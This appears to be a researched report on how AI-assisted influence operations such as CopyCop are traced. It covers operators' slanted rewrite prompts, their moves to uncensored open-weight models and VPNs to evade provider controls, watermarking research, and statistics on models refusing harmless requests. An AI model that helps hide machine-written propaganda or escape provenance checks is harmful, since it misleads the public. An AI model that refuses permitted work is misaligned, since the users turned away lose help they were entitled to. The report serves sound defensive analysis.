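CopyCop is a Russian network of fake news websites. The security vendor Recorded Future describes its early methods in detail in *Russia-Linked CopyCop Uses LLMs to Weaponize Influence Content at Scale* (2024). By March 2024 the network had published over 19,000 articles and was adding about one an hour. Many were copies of real news stories that a language model had translated or rewritten with a political slant.

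Recorded Future first recognised the machine-written text from phrases such as "an AI language model". Its analysts then found the same prompt in over 90 articles on the site Great British Geopolitics, asking for a rewrite "taking a conservative stance against the liberal policies of the Macron administration". Another leaked passage listed who should look good (Republicans and Russia, among others) and who should look bad (Democrats, big corporations and the war in Ukraine). The 90 articles alone were about 0.5% of the network's output at the time. From other signs in the text, Recorded Future judged that the operators were very likely using OpenAI's models.

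As with fox8, the leaks revealed the method, but most of the evidence about who ran the sites came from elsewhere. The twelve websites shared security certificates, page designs and hosting. Some image files had names in Cyrillic, which the analysts traced to headlines on the Russian news site Gazeta. The sites had close technical ties to DCWeekly, a site run by John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy who had fled to Moscow.

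By September 2025 the network had changed models, according to Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025). The company judged it very likely that CopyCop was running uncensored models on its own servers, probably versions of Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta. It named two candidates, including a Dolphin model. Some of the evidence came from Dougan, who had mentioned an "uncensored" Llama model at a Moscow round table in January 2025. He had also appeared on French television with a script on screen that used software for running models locally.

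Two other sources support the part of this account about the server. In October 2024 the Washington Post reported on more than 150 documents that a European intelligence service had obtained, in an article that the Sun Journal republished. According to the documents, an officer of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, had funded Dougan, and a new server with its own AI generator began operating that summer. The U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia That Attempted to Interfere*, published on 31 December 2024, describes what looks like the same arrangement. According to Treasury, the GRU paid a Moscow institute to build and maintain an AI server and helped pay the rent for the apartment that housed it.

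The Post and the Treasury may have relied on some of the same intelligence, so they are not necessarily independent. Neither names the model, so the evidence that it was Llama comes mainly from Recorded Future's analysis and Dougan's later remarks. The Treasury also doesn't name Dougan or CopyCop. Dougan told the Post that he had no connection with the GRU and that somebody must have fabricated the documents.

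CopyCop's articles still contained stray model output after the switch. One, dated 19 February 2025, included a notice that the model's knowledge ended in January 2023. Recorded Future used that date as a clue to the model, but the clue is weak because Recorded Future gives a cutoff of March 2023 for the closest match, and models' statements about their own cutoffs are often wrong. Another article contained a request for more context, which the model had produced instead of an answer in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. In June 2025, a supposed exclusive about Russian plans to retaliate against Ukraine ended with a note that the tone was "objective and factual".

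Recorded Future suggests that uncensored models are more likely to make such mistakes, because removing refusals can damage a model's ability to follow instructions. This may be part of the explanation, but both candidate models have only about 8 billion parameters, and small models tend to be less reliable with formatting even when unaltered.

The operators had plenty of warning, because Recorded Future published their leaked prompts in May 2024. They evidently followed such coverage, since in March 2025 they registered a website parodying NewsGuard, which had investigated them. A trace built into OpenAI's models would have stopped working on both networks once they switched to open-weight models, but both kept making the careless mistakes that had exposed their prompts. As with filtering, though, researchers can observe only the careless operators.

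### Did exposure cause the switches?

If leaked text drove these operators to open-weight models, a provider that made its text easier to trace would probably drive more of them away, though there is little evidence for this.

The Clemson network switched about three months before Linvill and Warren published their report, so the report can't have caused the switch. The researchers found no sign that X had suspended any of the network's earlier accounts. OpenAI could have cut off the operator privately, or the operator could have noticed the embarrassing reply to Senator Brown, but the report gives no reason for the switch.

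Refusals are a plausible reason the operator chose Dolphin, a model known for seldom refusing. The operator also used instructions that Dolphin's creator had written to make refusals even rarer, but someone who picked the model for another reason might have copied those recommended instructions anyway. Cost could also have mattered, because running a model on one's own machine involves no fee per post, and the network's output rose sharply from mid-June. The presidential debate later that month is another obvious reason for the increase.

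According to the Post, CopyCop's sites began having trouble accessing Western AI systems in the spring of 2024. One of its domains was blocked around the same time, and Dougan started asking for a server that would end the network's dependence on Western technology. The Treasury gives a similar motive, saying the aim was to avoid foreign web hosts that would block the operation. Both accounts describe a loss of service, and neither mentions models refusing particular requests.

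Exposure may have contributed to that loss of access. Researchers at Clemson, Microsoft and NewsGuard had publicly linked the sites to Dougan, and a provider that reads such a report can close his accounts. But much of this research relied on IP addresses and domains, so CopyCop might have lost access even if its articles had never contained a leaked prompt. Clint Watts, the head of Microsoft's Threat Analysis Center, told the Post that producing content in-house made Dougan harder to detect and restrict.

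At the Moscow round table, Dougan complained about the models' slant. He said there were "no very good models for AI to amplify Russian news" and wanted to train models from a Russian perspective. The network had its own server by then, but the models available to it were still Western in origin, so an uncensored model evidently didn't solve this problem.

CopyCop is therefore best explained by blocked access, while the Clemson case is unresolved. Neither case tests how operators would react to an announced trace, since OpenAI hadn't announced one. Closing abusive accounts will push some operators towards open-weight models even without a trace, and a built-in trace would add another reason to leave.

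Many operators keep using hosted models, or return to them. In August 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts promoting a think tank that the company considers the core of a Russian influence operation. OpenAI doesn't offer its models in Russia, so the operators had used VPNs to disguise their location. OpenAI said they had also told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic clues that they were Russian. They were thinking about traces in their text, but they still used a service whose provider could read their requests.

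### How many uncensored models are there?

In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. By September 2025, Hugging Face had 8,608 repositories (download pages) whose names or descriptions suggested that someone had weakened or removed a model's safety training. Sokhansanj then sent unsafe requests, including some for election disinformation, to 20 altered models and 5 unaltered ones.

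| Models tested | Average share of unsafe requests answered, fully or partly |
|---|---|
| 5 unaltered | 19.2% |
| 20 altered | 80.0% |

The gap between altered and unaltered models may be wider than the averages show, because one poorly protected unaltered model complied with 39% of the requests and raised its group's average. The other four unaltered models averaged about 14%. Larger altered models did not consistently comply more often, and some with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

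Even so, the altered models failed to comply with a fifth of the requests. About 3 percentage points of that were errors and nonsense. The models declined or otherwise failed to answer the rest, roughly one request in six. Dolphin's refusal in the Clemson network was therefore not very unusual. For the same reason, if the developer of an open-weight model trained a planted phrase into its refusals, a few refusals from altered copies might still contain the phrase.

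The 8,608 repositories include many copies of the same models. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted originals separately and found 3,471 between January 2024 and March 2026, plus 8,164 repackaged copies, most in formats suited to ordinary computers. These numbers are approximate because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its accuracy against human labels. New originals appeared at about 89 a month until the autumn of 2025 and about 338 a month afterwards.

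The copies make a model hard to withdraw after release. If Hugging Face deletes the original, people can still download copies from other accounts and sites. Releasing a replacement with a built-in trace would also have limited effect, because the old version would remain available.

It is harder to say how much of this supply goes to misuse. 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub, a site for sharing code, that used or recommended uncensored models. Dolphin models powered 30% of them. The team classed a quarter of the 1,643 as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous, meaning they had both legitimate and harmful uses. Sokhansanj's repositories together had about 43 million downloads, only slightly more than the 38 million for a single popular unaltered model. Uncensored models are therefore still a small part of open-weight use.

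An operator doesn't depend on a particular developer being lenient either. University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* reports that researchers bypassed the safety protections of all 21 leading open-weight models they tested.

### What does an operator give up?

Operators who left a commercial provider used to have to accept a much weaker model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the current gap. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

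The gap was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. It has since grown to 93, and it will grow by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a wider gap for cybersecurity. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, reports in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) that in September the best open model trailed the best closed one by three index points at 60% of the price.

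Even a gap of several months probably matters little to a propagandist, because rewriting a news story or writing a two-sentence reply doesn't require the best model of 2026. CopyCop seems to have managed in 2025 with a model of about 8 billion parameters, which fits on a good consumer graphics card.

CopyCop's audience apparently didn't shrink after the switch. According to the Post, NewsGuard counted 37.7 million views by May 2024 and 64 million by October. The later total starts in September 2023. If the earlier one does too, the network averaged about 4.7 million views a month before May and 5.3 million afterwards. An approaching election could easily explain the small rise. The network's most successful items were fake videos and hand-made stories rather than the thousands of rewritten articles, so the quality of the text model may not have mattered much.

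Larger open-weight models are less convenient. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take up some 2,200 gigabytes at two bytes each, compared with 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters. Few operators could run Ergo at home. They could rent computing power or pay a company to run the model for them, but that company might keep a record of their requests, which is one of the things they were trying to avoid.

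*These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (Michigan Public, 2026) points out that when a small model runs on a private machine, its developer can't see the requests. OpenAI could have matched the Clemson network's early posts with its own records, as it did for Bad Grammar, but not the later ones written with Dolphin. An operator who switches to an open-weight model therefore removes both the provider's best evidence and the built-in trace left by refusals and disclaimers.

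Switching to an uncensored model costs operators little money. 10a Labs describes a commercial service that charges $0.20 per million input tokens for one. If each of the Clemson network's 130,000 posts needed a 500-token prompt, the prompts would have cost about $13 in total, plus a charge for the output. The main obstacles to switching are the effort of setting up the software and the extra mistakes that a weaker model makes. The August 2026 case suggests that these obstacles still keep some operators on ChatGPT.

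### Can the weights themselves carry a watermark?

The watermarks in Claude and Gemini depend on software that influences each word the model chooses. Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls that software and can turn off the watermarking. Several research teams have therefore tried to change the model's parameters so that it produces watermarked text without that software.

In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2024) generated text with an ordinary watermark and trained a model on it until the model reproduced the watermark without any special software. But the model lost the watermark when they trained it further on normal text.

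Block, Sekhari and Rakhlin (2025), in *GaussMark*, instead added a small amount of random noise to some of the parameters before release. The noise serves as the secret key. To test a text $y$, the developer works out how the original parameters $\theta$ would have to change to make that text more likely, and checks whether the noise $\xi$ points in a similar direction:

$$\psi=\frac{\langle \xi,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\rangle}{\sigma\,\lVert\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y)\rVert}$$

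Here $p_\theta(y)$ is the probability that the original model gives the text, the gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction of change that would raise that probability fastest, and $\sigma$ is the size of the noise. If the text is unrelated to the marked model, $\psi$ behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution, so the developer can interpret it like the green-list detector's $z$. Text from the marked model tends to score higher because the noise makes some word choices slightly more likely.

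The method works only if the developer keeps the original parameters secret. Anyone who had both versions could subtract one from the other and recover the noise. It is too late to mark Llama 3 this way because many people already have the unmarked version.

Christ, Gunn and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, used a simpler kind of noise, which permanently makes each token in the vocabulary slightly more or less likely. They proved that an attacker with limited knowledge can't remove the watermark without spoiling the model's output. In their experiments, when an attacker added more random noise, the quality score dropped to 0 out of 100 before detection fell to 50%.

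People usually alter open-weight models by training them further, merging them with others or compressing them to fit on smaller machines, and rarely by adding random noise. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2025) tested existing watermarking methods against these changes and concluded that none was durable. *MarkTune* (2025) presents a later method that trains the model to strengthen the GaussMark signal while preserving the quality of its text, and reports that the watermark withstands attempts to remove it by further training.

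A mark's durability matters more for an open-weight model than for a commercial one, because the copies most likely to be misused are also the ones people have altered most. Before a copy reaches a botnet, one person may have removed its refusals and another may have compressed it. The mark would have to survive both changes and still be detectable in short or edited posts, where any watermark is hard to detect.

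Even a mark that survived would identify only the model. Everyone who downloads the same file gets the same mark, so the developer couldn't use it to tell a propagandist from a novelist. A developer could put different noise in each download, but a shared copy could then be traced only to the person who first shared it, and Hugging Face's users share thousands of copies.

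## What would built-in traces cost honest users?

An operator who switches to an open-weight model avoids the provider's built-in trace, but the provider's ordinary customers would still be subject to any effects it has on their answers, reputations and privacy. A phrase in refusals would affect only people whose requests a model declines, though many of them have asked for nothing harmful.

### How often models refuse harmless requests

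Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent 5,914 harmless prompts to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A reply counted as a refusal only if two models from other companies both judged it to be one. The prompts came from public test sets, most of which collect requests that sound dangerous but aren't, such as how to kill a Python process (stop a running program). Results varied widely between the sets:

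| Test set | Harmless prompts | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4% | 2.8% |
| OKTest | 300 | 0.3% | 1.7% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 1.5% | 5.7% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2% | 32.8% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.2% | 45.2% |

Few everyday requests sound dangerous, so the rate in ordinary use is probably closer to the top rows, or lower. These figures also leave out requests that a provider's classifier blocks. Anthropic's classifiers stopped 517 of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, while the model itself declined about 320. A phrase trained into the model wouldn't appear in those 517 cases unless Anthropic's software added it.

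People in some professions would see the phrase much more often. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7% of the benign biology requests in *RefusalBench* (2026). Mistral Large 3, DeepSeek R1 and Amazon Nova Pro each refused less than 1% of the whole set, which includes more sensitive requests. The 91.7% is a rough figure because the benign group has only 12 prompts, each tried five times, but the gap between the models is too large for the small sample to explain.

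Because most requests are harmless, even a low error rate can mark many honest people. Suppose one request in 100 is harmful, and a model refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 1% of the harmless ones. Out of 10,000 requests, it would refuse 80 harmful ones and 99 harmless ones, so more than half of the marked refusals would belong to people who had done nothing wrong.

The phrase does little direct harm to each of these people, since it only adds a few words to a reply that was already unhelpful. But if the phrase came to be known as a sign of misuse, a biologist with a routine question would receive something that looks like an accusation.

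### Why providers have been cutting this kind of text

A conspicuous phrase would also reverse several years of work on making models less repetitive. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, each asked three times. It measured how often their answers included statements such as "I am an AI" or "I am not qualified to give medical advice". The rate fell from 26.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only model from 2022, to 0.97% for the 2025 models. Two of the 2025 models, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, never included one.

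The starting figure depends on one model, which included a disclaimer in 80.7% of its answers about mental health, so a different mix of questions would have changed it. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer. They measured how often models describe themselves as unqualified machines, so models may still be giving other kinds of caution. The decline in self-description matters more to investigators, because self-description exposed fox8.

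Sharma and colleagues couldn't establish the cause because the companies don't disclose how they design such features. They found that models which read medical images more accurately gave fewer disclaimers (correlation of −0.64). Companies may have thought the warnings less necessary as the models improved, but accuracy and disclaimers could also have changed over the same years for unrelated reasons.

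OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which set out how each company wants its models to behave, both treat needless warnings and caveats as faults. A caveat attached to every answer makes the answers longer without helping readers tell the risky ones from the safe ones.

Developers have moved away from flat refusals for a related reason. Many questions could come from either an honest person or a malicious one, and a refusal gives the honest person no help. With GPT-5, in August 2025, OpenAI began training its models to give whatever part of an answer is safe, instead of choosing between full help and none. An experiment by Jordan suggests that models can often give a partial answer. It took 265 requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that models sometimes refused, and rewrote them as requests for an explanation of the same topic. The models then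 answered 263 of the rewritten requests every time.

A refusal phrase has no obvious place in a partial answer, and the remaining refusals have become less uniform. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of GPT-4o's 144 barest refusals were identical, while newer models vary their wording and give reasons. A reason can help an honest user rephrase the question or look elsewhere. A provider that wanted searchable refusals could keep the reason and add a standard phrase.

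Sharma and colleagues make the best argument on the other side. They want every medical answer to carry a disclaimer because patients may mistake a fluent answer for a doctor's advice. If they are right, a provider could use the disclaimer as a trace that also protects the reader. However, they want the wording to adapt to the seriousness of each case, and a searchable trace needs fixed wording.

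### Does a watermark make the writing worse?

A watermark adds no boilerplate, but some writers still object to it. Daring Fireball's *Anthropic’s ‘Watermark’ Text Adulteration in Claude Is a Perversion of Writing* (2026) argues that a writing tool shouldn't give up "an iota of clarity" to embed hidden clues about where the text came from.

Anthropic replies that users give up nothing, because the watermark changes only the source of the randomness in Claude's word choices. In internal tests, the company found no effect on content, creativity or readability. In a controlled study of the method, people who compared marked and unmarked answers side by side saw no difference in quality.

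This is good evidence that the average reader loses nothing, but it can't rule out an occasional slightly worse word. It also doesn't address writers who object to hidden marks on principle. They can't avoid the mark by choosing a different Claude product, because Anthropic applies it in the model.

### Suspicion of people who used a model lawfully

About three quarters of the accounts that Yang and Menczer checked by hand seemed to belong to people, many of whom were sharing something ChatGPT had written. People would quote a planted phrase in the same way. Journalists would print it when the provider announced it, and others would soon use it in jokes. A search engine can't recognise these quotations and jokes from their context, as a reader usually can.

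Watermarks create a different problem because they turn up in text that people present, often legitimately, as entirely their own work. As Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) points out, a press officer who drafts a release and has Claude clean it up or translate it could end up with a watermarked document. Anthropic says the mark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text it heavily edited.

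The EU's AI Act doesn't require marks on text that a model has only helped edit in standard ways, such as correcting grammar. The Next Web (2026) notes that Anthropic applies its mark at the model level, so the mark covers these edits too. A proofread text will often escape detection because Claude chose very few of its words, but a translation carries the full mark.

People who write in a second language are more exposed than others to harm from built-in traces. OpenAI said in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that its research suggested a text watermark could disproportionately affect some groups, for example by stigmatising AI as a writing tool for non-native English speakers.

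Ordinary AI detectors have already wrongly flagged writing by non-native English speakers. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English proficiency test. On average, the detectors attributed about 61% of the essays to AI. They made far fewer mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The detectors of that time tended to treat simple, predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people often write that way in a second language.

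A watermark detector shouldn't repeat this error, because a person's vocabulary is unrelated to the secret key. The unfairness OpenAI described would remain even if the detector never made a mistake. A Korean engineer who has Claude translate a report gets a watermarked text, while an American colleague who writes the same report unaided doesn't.

Being identified as an AI user can harm someone even when the use is allowed. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona reported in 2025 on 13 experiments in which people placed less trust in those who disclosed that they had used AI. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use. A built-in trace exposes people in this way, so it could harm someone who had no duty to disclose anything.

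Detectors also make mistakes. At a 1% false positive rate, as in OpenAI's tests, a lecturer who checks 30 essays that students wrote themselves has a 26% chance of wrongly flagging at least one ($1-0.99^{30}$). Over ten such assignments, the chance is 95%.

The best answer to these worries is to treat the trace as a lead, as Yang and Menczer did with fox8, and to control who can look for it. Both companies already restrict who can use their detectors. Anthropic gives educational organisations access, but warns that a detected mark is "not fully conclusive". But if a planted phrase is public, anyone can search for it and draw their own conclusions.

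### Anyone can type a refusal

The forged error message of June 2024 shows how readily people accept a convincing leak. The X account behind it, hisvault.eth, appeared to post a piece of code by accident. Daily Dot (2024) reported at the time that the code listed "RU" as the origin and contained a prompt telling the account to argue for the Trump administration in English. One X user joked that the FSB, Russia's security service, had forgotten to pay its AI bill.

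OpenAI later concluded that somebody had probably written the message by hand. The code wasn't valid JSON and got the name of OpenAI's model wrong. In one screenshot, the original post had five reposts, 14 quotes and three likes, but posts about it spread at least a thousand times further and led to questions from the press. OpenAI thought the hoax was popular partly because it matched a belief that Russian trolls are "sometimes laughably inept".

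The people who laughed at the account were right that a model was involved, but OpenAI found no Russian campaign. The customer responsible, whom OpenAI banned, had mostly instructed the model to argue about subjects ranging from motorcycles to whether the world is flat.

Outsiders could spot the broken code, and someone published a debunking. Only OpenAI could check the account's posts against what its models had generated, and its findings appeared in October, more than three months after the joke had spread. A more careful forger would have corrected the code. A fixed refusal phrase would be even easier to forge, and the provider's announcement would make a fake look authoritative.

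The possibility of forgery also helps real botnet operators, who can dismiss a leaked refusal as a joke or a smear if anyone could have typed it. That excuse could protect a single account, but hardly a network the size of fox8.

If refusals carried a secret mark, the provider could check a suspicious one against its codes and say within hours whether it was genuine. But anyone with an account can get a genuine refusal instead of forging one. The person behind hisvault.eth could have asked ChatGPT in Russian for something forbidden and posted the refusal. OpenAI would then have had to confirm that its model wrote the text, even though the story people inferred from it was false.

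### What happened with the printers

For decades, many colour laser printers have covered each page with yellow dots about a tenth of a millimetre across, too faint for most people to notice. The dots encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The pattern can repeat about 150 times on an A4 sheet, so a torn piece may be enough to read it.

Xerox and Canon developed the codes in the mid-1980s, when people feared that colour copiers would be used to counterfeit banknotes. The public found out only in October 2004, after Dutch authorities had used the codes to track counterfeiters. Until then, apparently only the manufacturers and the authorities they helped could read the dots.

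Within about a year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, had asked people to send in sample pages and worked out one of Xerox's patterns. Anyone with a scanner or a magnifying glass could then read the code on pages from those printers, including pages printed years earlier by people who had never heard of the code. The serial number doesn't contain a name, but someone might find one through a sales record or by visiting the office where the printer is.

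The best-known case since then involves Reality Winner, a contractor who leaked a National Security Agency report in 2017. The Intercept published the document with its dots visible, and journalists and security experts suggested that this helped the authorities identify Winner. The authorities may not have needed the dots. According to the FBI's affidavit, an internal audit found that six people had printed the report and that Winner had emailed The Intercept from a work computer. But the dots would have worked against a source who left no other evidence.

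In 2018, researchers at TU Dresden examined 106 printer models from 18 manufacturers and found four schemes for coding information in tracking dots. To help whistleblowers, they said, they released software that hides the code by printing extra dots over it. Counterfeiters can use the same software. The people still exposed are mostly those who don't know about the dots, and a built-in AI trace would likewise mostly expose operators who don't know about it.

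Printer codes have also helped honest people. In 2025, card collectors used them to show that supposed Pokémon prototypes from the 1990s were printed in 2024. The collectors needed only the date, so a code without a serial number would have worked just as well.

A customer code in a model's text would raise the same issue on a larger scale. A whistleblower might ask a model to tidy up an anonymous complaint, and a dissident might use one to translate a post. If every answer carried a code, anyone who obtained the provider's list, such as a hacker, a dishonest employee or a government with a court order, could connect those texts to an account. The provider couldn't remove the code from texts that people had already published, just as Xerox couldn't withdraw the dots.

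A code confined to refusals would be much less dangerous, because whistleblowers have little reason to publish refusals. But users often share absurd refusals to complain about them, and someone who did so under a pseudonym would also be publishing their customer number.

Supporters of customer codes can reasonably argue that a code gives a provider little new power over recent text, because the provider's records already show who sent each request. But a code in a public post would still identify the customer after the provider deletes those records, for as long as the list matching codes to customers exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have so far avoided this problem by leaving customer codes out of their watermarks.

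### OpenAI's change of position

In 2024, a provider could still decide whether a watermark was good for business. The Decoder (2024), summarising a Wall Street Journal report, said that OpenAI had been discussing a detector for ChatGPT's text for about two years and that the tool had been ready for about a year. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button".

An OpenAI survey in April 2023 found that people around the world supported the idea of an AI detection tool by four to one, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Willison (2024). But in another OpenAI survey, almost 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI watermarked its text, according to Search Engine Journal. The Wall Street Journal reported that the question was about a watermark that a rival didn't have.

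That condition matters because the answers suggest that users might leave for an unmarked competitor but give little evidence of what they would do if every major model had a mark. The answers are also statements of intention, and people often threaten to leave a service and then stay.

OpenAI gave other reasons in public. In August 2024 it said that its method was highly accurate and could withstand paraphrasing, but that users could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking the model to put a special character between all the words and then deleting the characters. Besides the effect on non-native speakers, it worried that even a low false positive rate would produce many errors across a large volume of text. It also said it was prioritizing images and audio because people widely saw them as riskier. These are serious reasons, but there is no public evidence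 of how much they influenced OpenAI compared with the survey.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to mark generated output in a machine-readable form, as far as technically feasible. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In June, the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling of AI-generated content* (2026) introduced a voluntary code that explains how to comply. The code's section on providers has 82 signatories, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

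OpenAI now does little more than the law requires. It marks text by default only in the EU, although Rijo reports that the company also plans to open-source the technology. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* still describes text watermarking as an early technology with "significant limitations".

Anthropic marks Claude's text worldwide because, it says, it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Outside Europe, a customer who dislikes watermarks can switch from Claude to ChatGPT, which is roughly the situation OpenAI's users were asked to imagine in a 2023 survey. Anthropic's sales over the next year or two should be better evidence than the survey of whether watermarks drive customers away, although customers choose models for many other reasons.

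None of this gives providers a commercial reason to mark refusals in particular. The Act requires them to make generated text detectable, and a phrase that appears only in refusals would leave nearly all of a model's output unmarked. Adding one would annoy the customers who were refused and still not meet the provider's legal duty.

### Which design costs whom?

The costs fall on different people depending on the design:

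| Design | Honest people affected | Main cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed phrase in every refusal | Anyone whose request the model declines | A more formulaic reply, and suspicion if they quote it |
| Refusal wording coded by customer | People who publish a refusal | The provider can identify them |
| Set reply to a challenge text | People who let a model answer their messages | Anyone can find out that they use one |
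| Watermark without a customer code | Everyone who publishes marked text | Suspicion over lawful writing help |
| Watermark with a customer code | Everyone who publishes marked text | The same suspicion, and loss of anonymity |

People other than investigators could misuse the challenge text. A manager could put it in an email to see which employees let a model draft their replies, and a prankster could make a shop's customer service assistant recite the fixed sentence. The provider couldn't easily limit this, because a challenge is useful to investigators only if they can send it to strangers.

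A fixed phrase in refusals slightly annoys many people. Nearly everyone would fail to notice a customer code in ordinary text, but a few people could lose a job or go to prison because of it. A survey of average users, like the one OpenAI ran in 2023, would hardly detect this rare but serious harm, so a company that relied on such surveys could easily choose the more dangerous design.

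## How else can misuse be traced?

If a provider has kept a copy of what its model wrote, it can connect a post with a customer without putting a code in the text. Social media companies can look for accounts that act together, anyone can run a detector on the wording, and the European Union and China now require some marking of AI output. Each method detects different parts of an operation, and several of the operations that OpenAI exposed in 2026 did much of their work outside published posts.

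### The operators' own paperwork

OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, describes a Russian operation the company named Dark Clark and an Iranian one it named Bogus Bylines. OpenAI had banned the ChatGPT accounts behind both.

The Russian operators made little use of ChatGPT to write propaganda. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly had it write reports to their superiors, and fake material was a minority of the work. They also ran a research organisation, the Social Research Center, whose staff in Latin America apparently didn't know they were working for Russians. Much of what the centre published was the staff's own research (Antoniuk, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, 2026), so even a perfect watermark detector would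 have found little in it.

The operators carried out their most successful trick largely by email. They posed as education officials in Peru and got some schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis. A Polish news report about one event then prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on people who professed support for Bandera. OpenAI rated the operation 5 on its six-point scale of reach, the highest rating of any operation it has reported disrupting (Lautman, 2026, *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network*). Outsiders couldn't have searched those emails for a planted phrase. OpenAI learned of the scheme because the operators described it in their reports.

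Such reports are not reliable evidence of what happened. In some, the operators exaggerated their successes or took credit for events they had nothing to do with, so OpenAI had to check their claims against published news. Darren Linvill, the Clemson University researcher who studied the network that switched to Dolphin, told NPR that the operators had used AI to save themselves work, "but in this case it helped get them caught".

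A trace in published text would have picked up more of the Iranian operation. Its operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish long articles and pitch them to editors. Roughly a dozen outlets published almost 100 of them. But an editor who found a watermark in one would have learned only that the contributor had used a model, as many honest freelancers do. Information from the social media companies revealed more about who was behind the articles. One of the invented journalists, Ervin B. Hoskins, claimed to be American, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that Instagram's transparency page placed the Hoskins account in Iran, and that X's showed it connecting through a "West Asia android app".

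A provider can learn about an operation that its model refused to help with. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a person linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same person later had it edit status reports suggesting that the campaign had gone ahead without its help. A phrase planted in the refusal would not have helped trace the campaign, because the person never posted the refusal.

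OpenAI's *Operation “Sneer Review”* (2025) describes another case, in which accounts that generated political posts in bulk also drafted internal performance reviews. Influence operations evidently involve a lot of administrative work, and operators have the same reasons as anyone else to use a chatbot for it.

### Matching a post to a customer

Suppose a researcher finds a refusal posted by a suspicious account and sends it to the AI provider. If the provider stores every answer with the time and the customer's account, its staff can search for the refusal's wording among the answers its model gave shortly before the post appeared.

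This works better for ordinary comments than for refusals. A model seldom writes the same 30-word comment twice, so a match usually leads to one customer, while a standard refusal may match thousands.

Timing can narrow the list. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose that 10,000 customers each receive the same refusal once a day, at random times, and that a bot publishes whatever it receives within a minute. There are 1,440 minutes in a day, so one leak would match about seven customers. If the bot leaks again the next day, the expected number of innocent customers who match both times is

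$$\frac{10{,}000}{1{,}440^2}\approx 0.005$$

Two leaks would then be enough to identify the operator's account almost every time. The method is much less effective if the operator schedules posts in advance, or if another customer receives so many refusals that some match by chance.

The provider can often avoid this problem by looking at the account's other posts. The refusal already shows that a model is probably writing for the account, and the account's ordinary comments have more distinctive wording than the refusal. Fox8's accounts published about 140 posts for every one that exposed them. A leaked refusal is therefore most useful to a provider as a reason to start looking, and it doesn't need to contain a customer code for that.

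OpenAI publishes the results of comparisons like this. In *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the company says that ChatGPT wrote social media posts promoting the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel, but that OpenAI's models did not generate the articles on the institute's website. Investigators followed the posts to the website, checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere.

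The website also contained an accidental trace that didn't come from ChatGPT. One article referred to Germany's "Svetofor coalition". Germans call this alliance the traffic-light coalition, and *svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The author had probably run a Slavic text through a translation program. The operators had told ChatGPT to hide any sign that they were Russian, but that instruction didn't cover text from another source.

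### What the records miss

A provider can match a post to one of its model's answers only while it still stores that answer. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, most of the fox8 refusals would have been too old to match by the time Yang and Menczer finished their search, which covered nearly seven months of tweets. Providers also agree with some business customers to store nothing.

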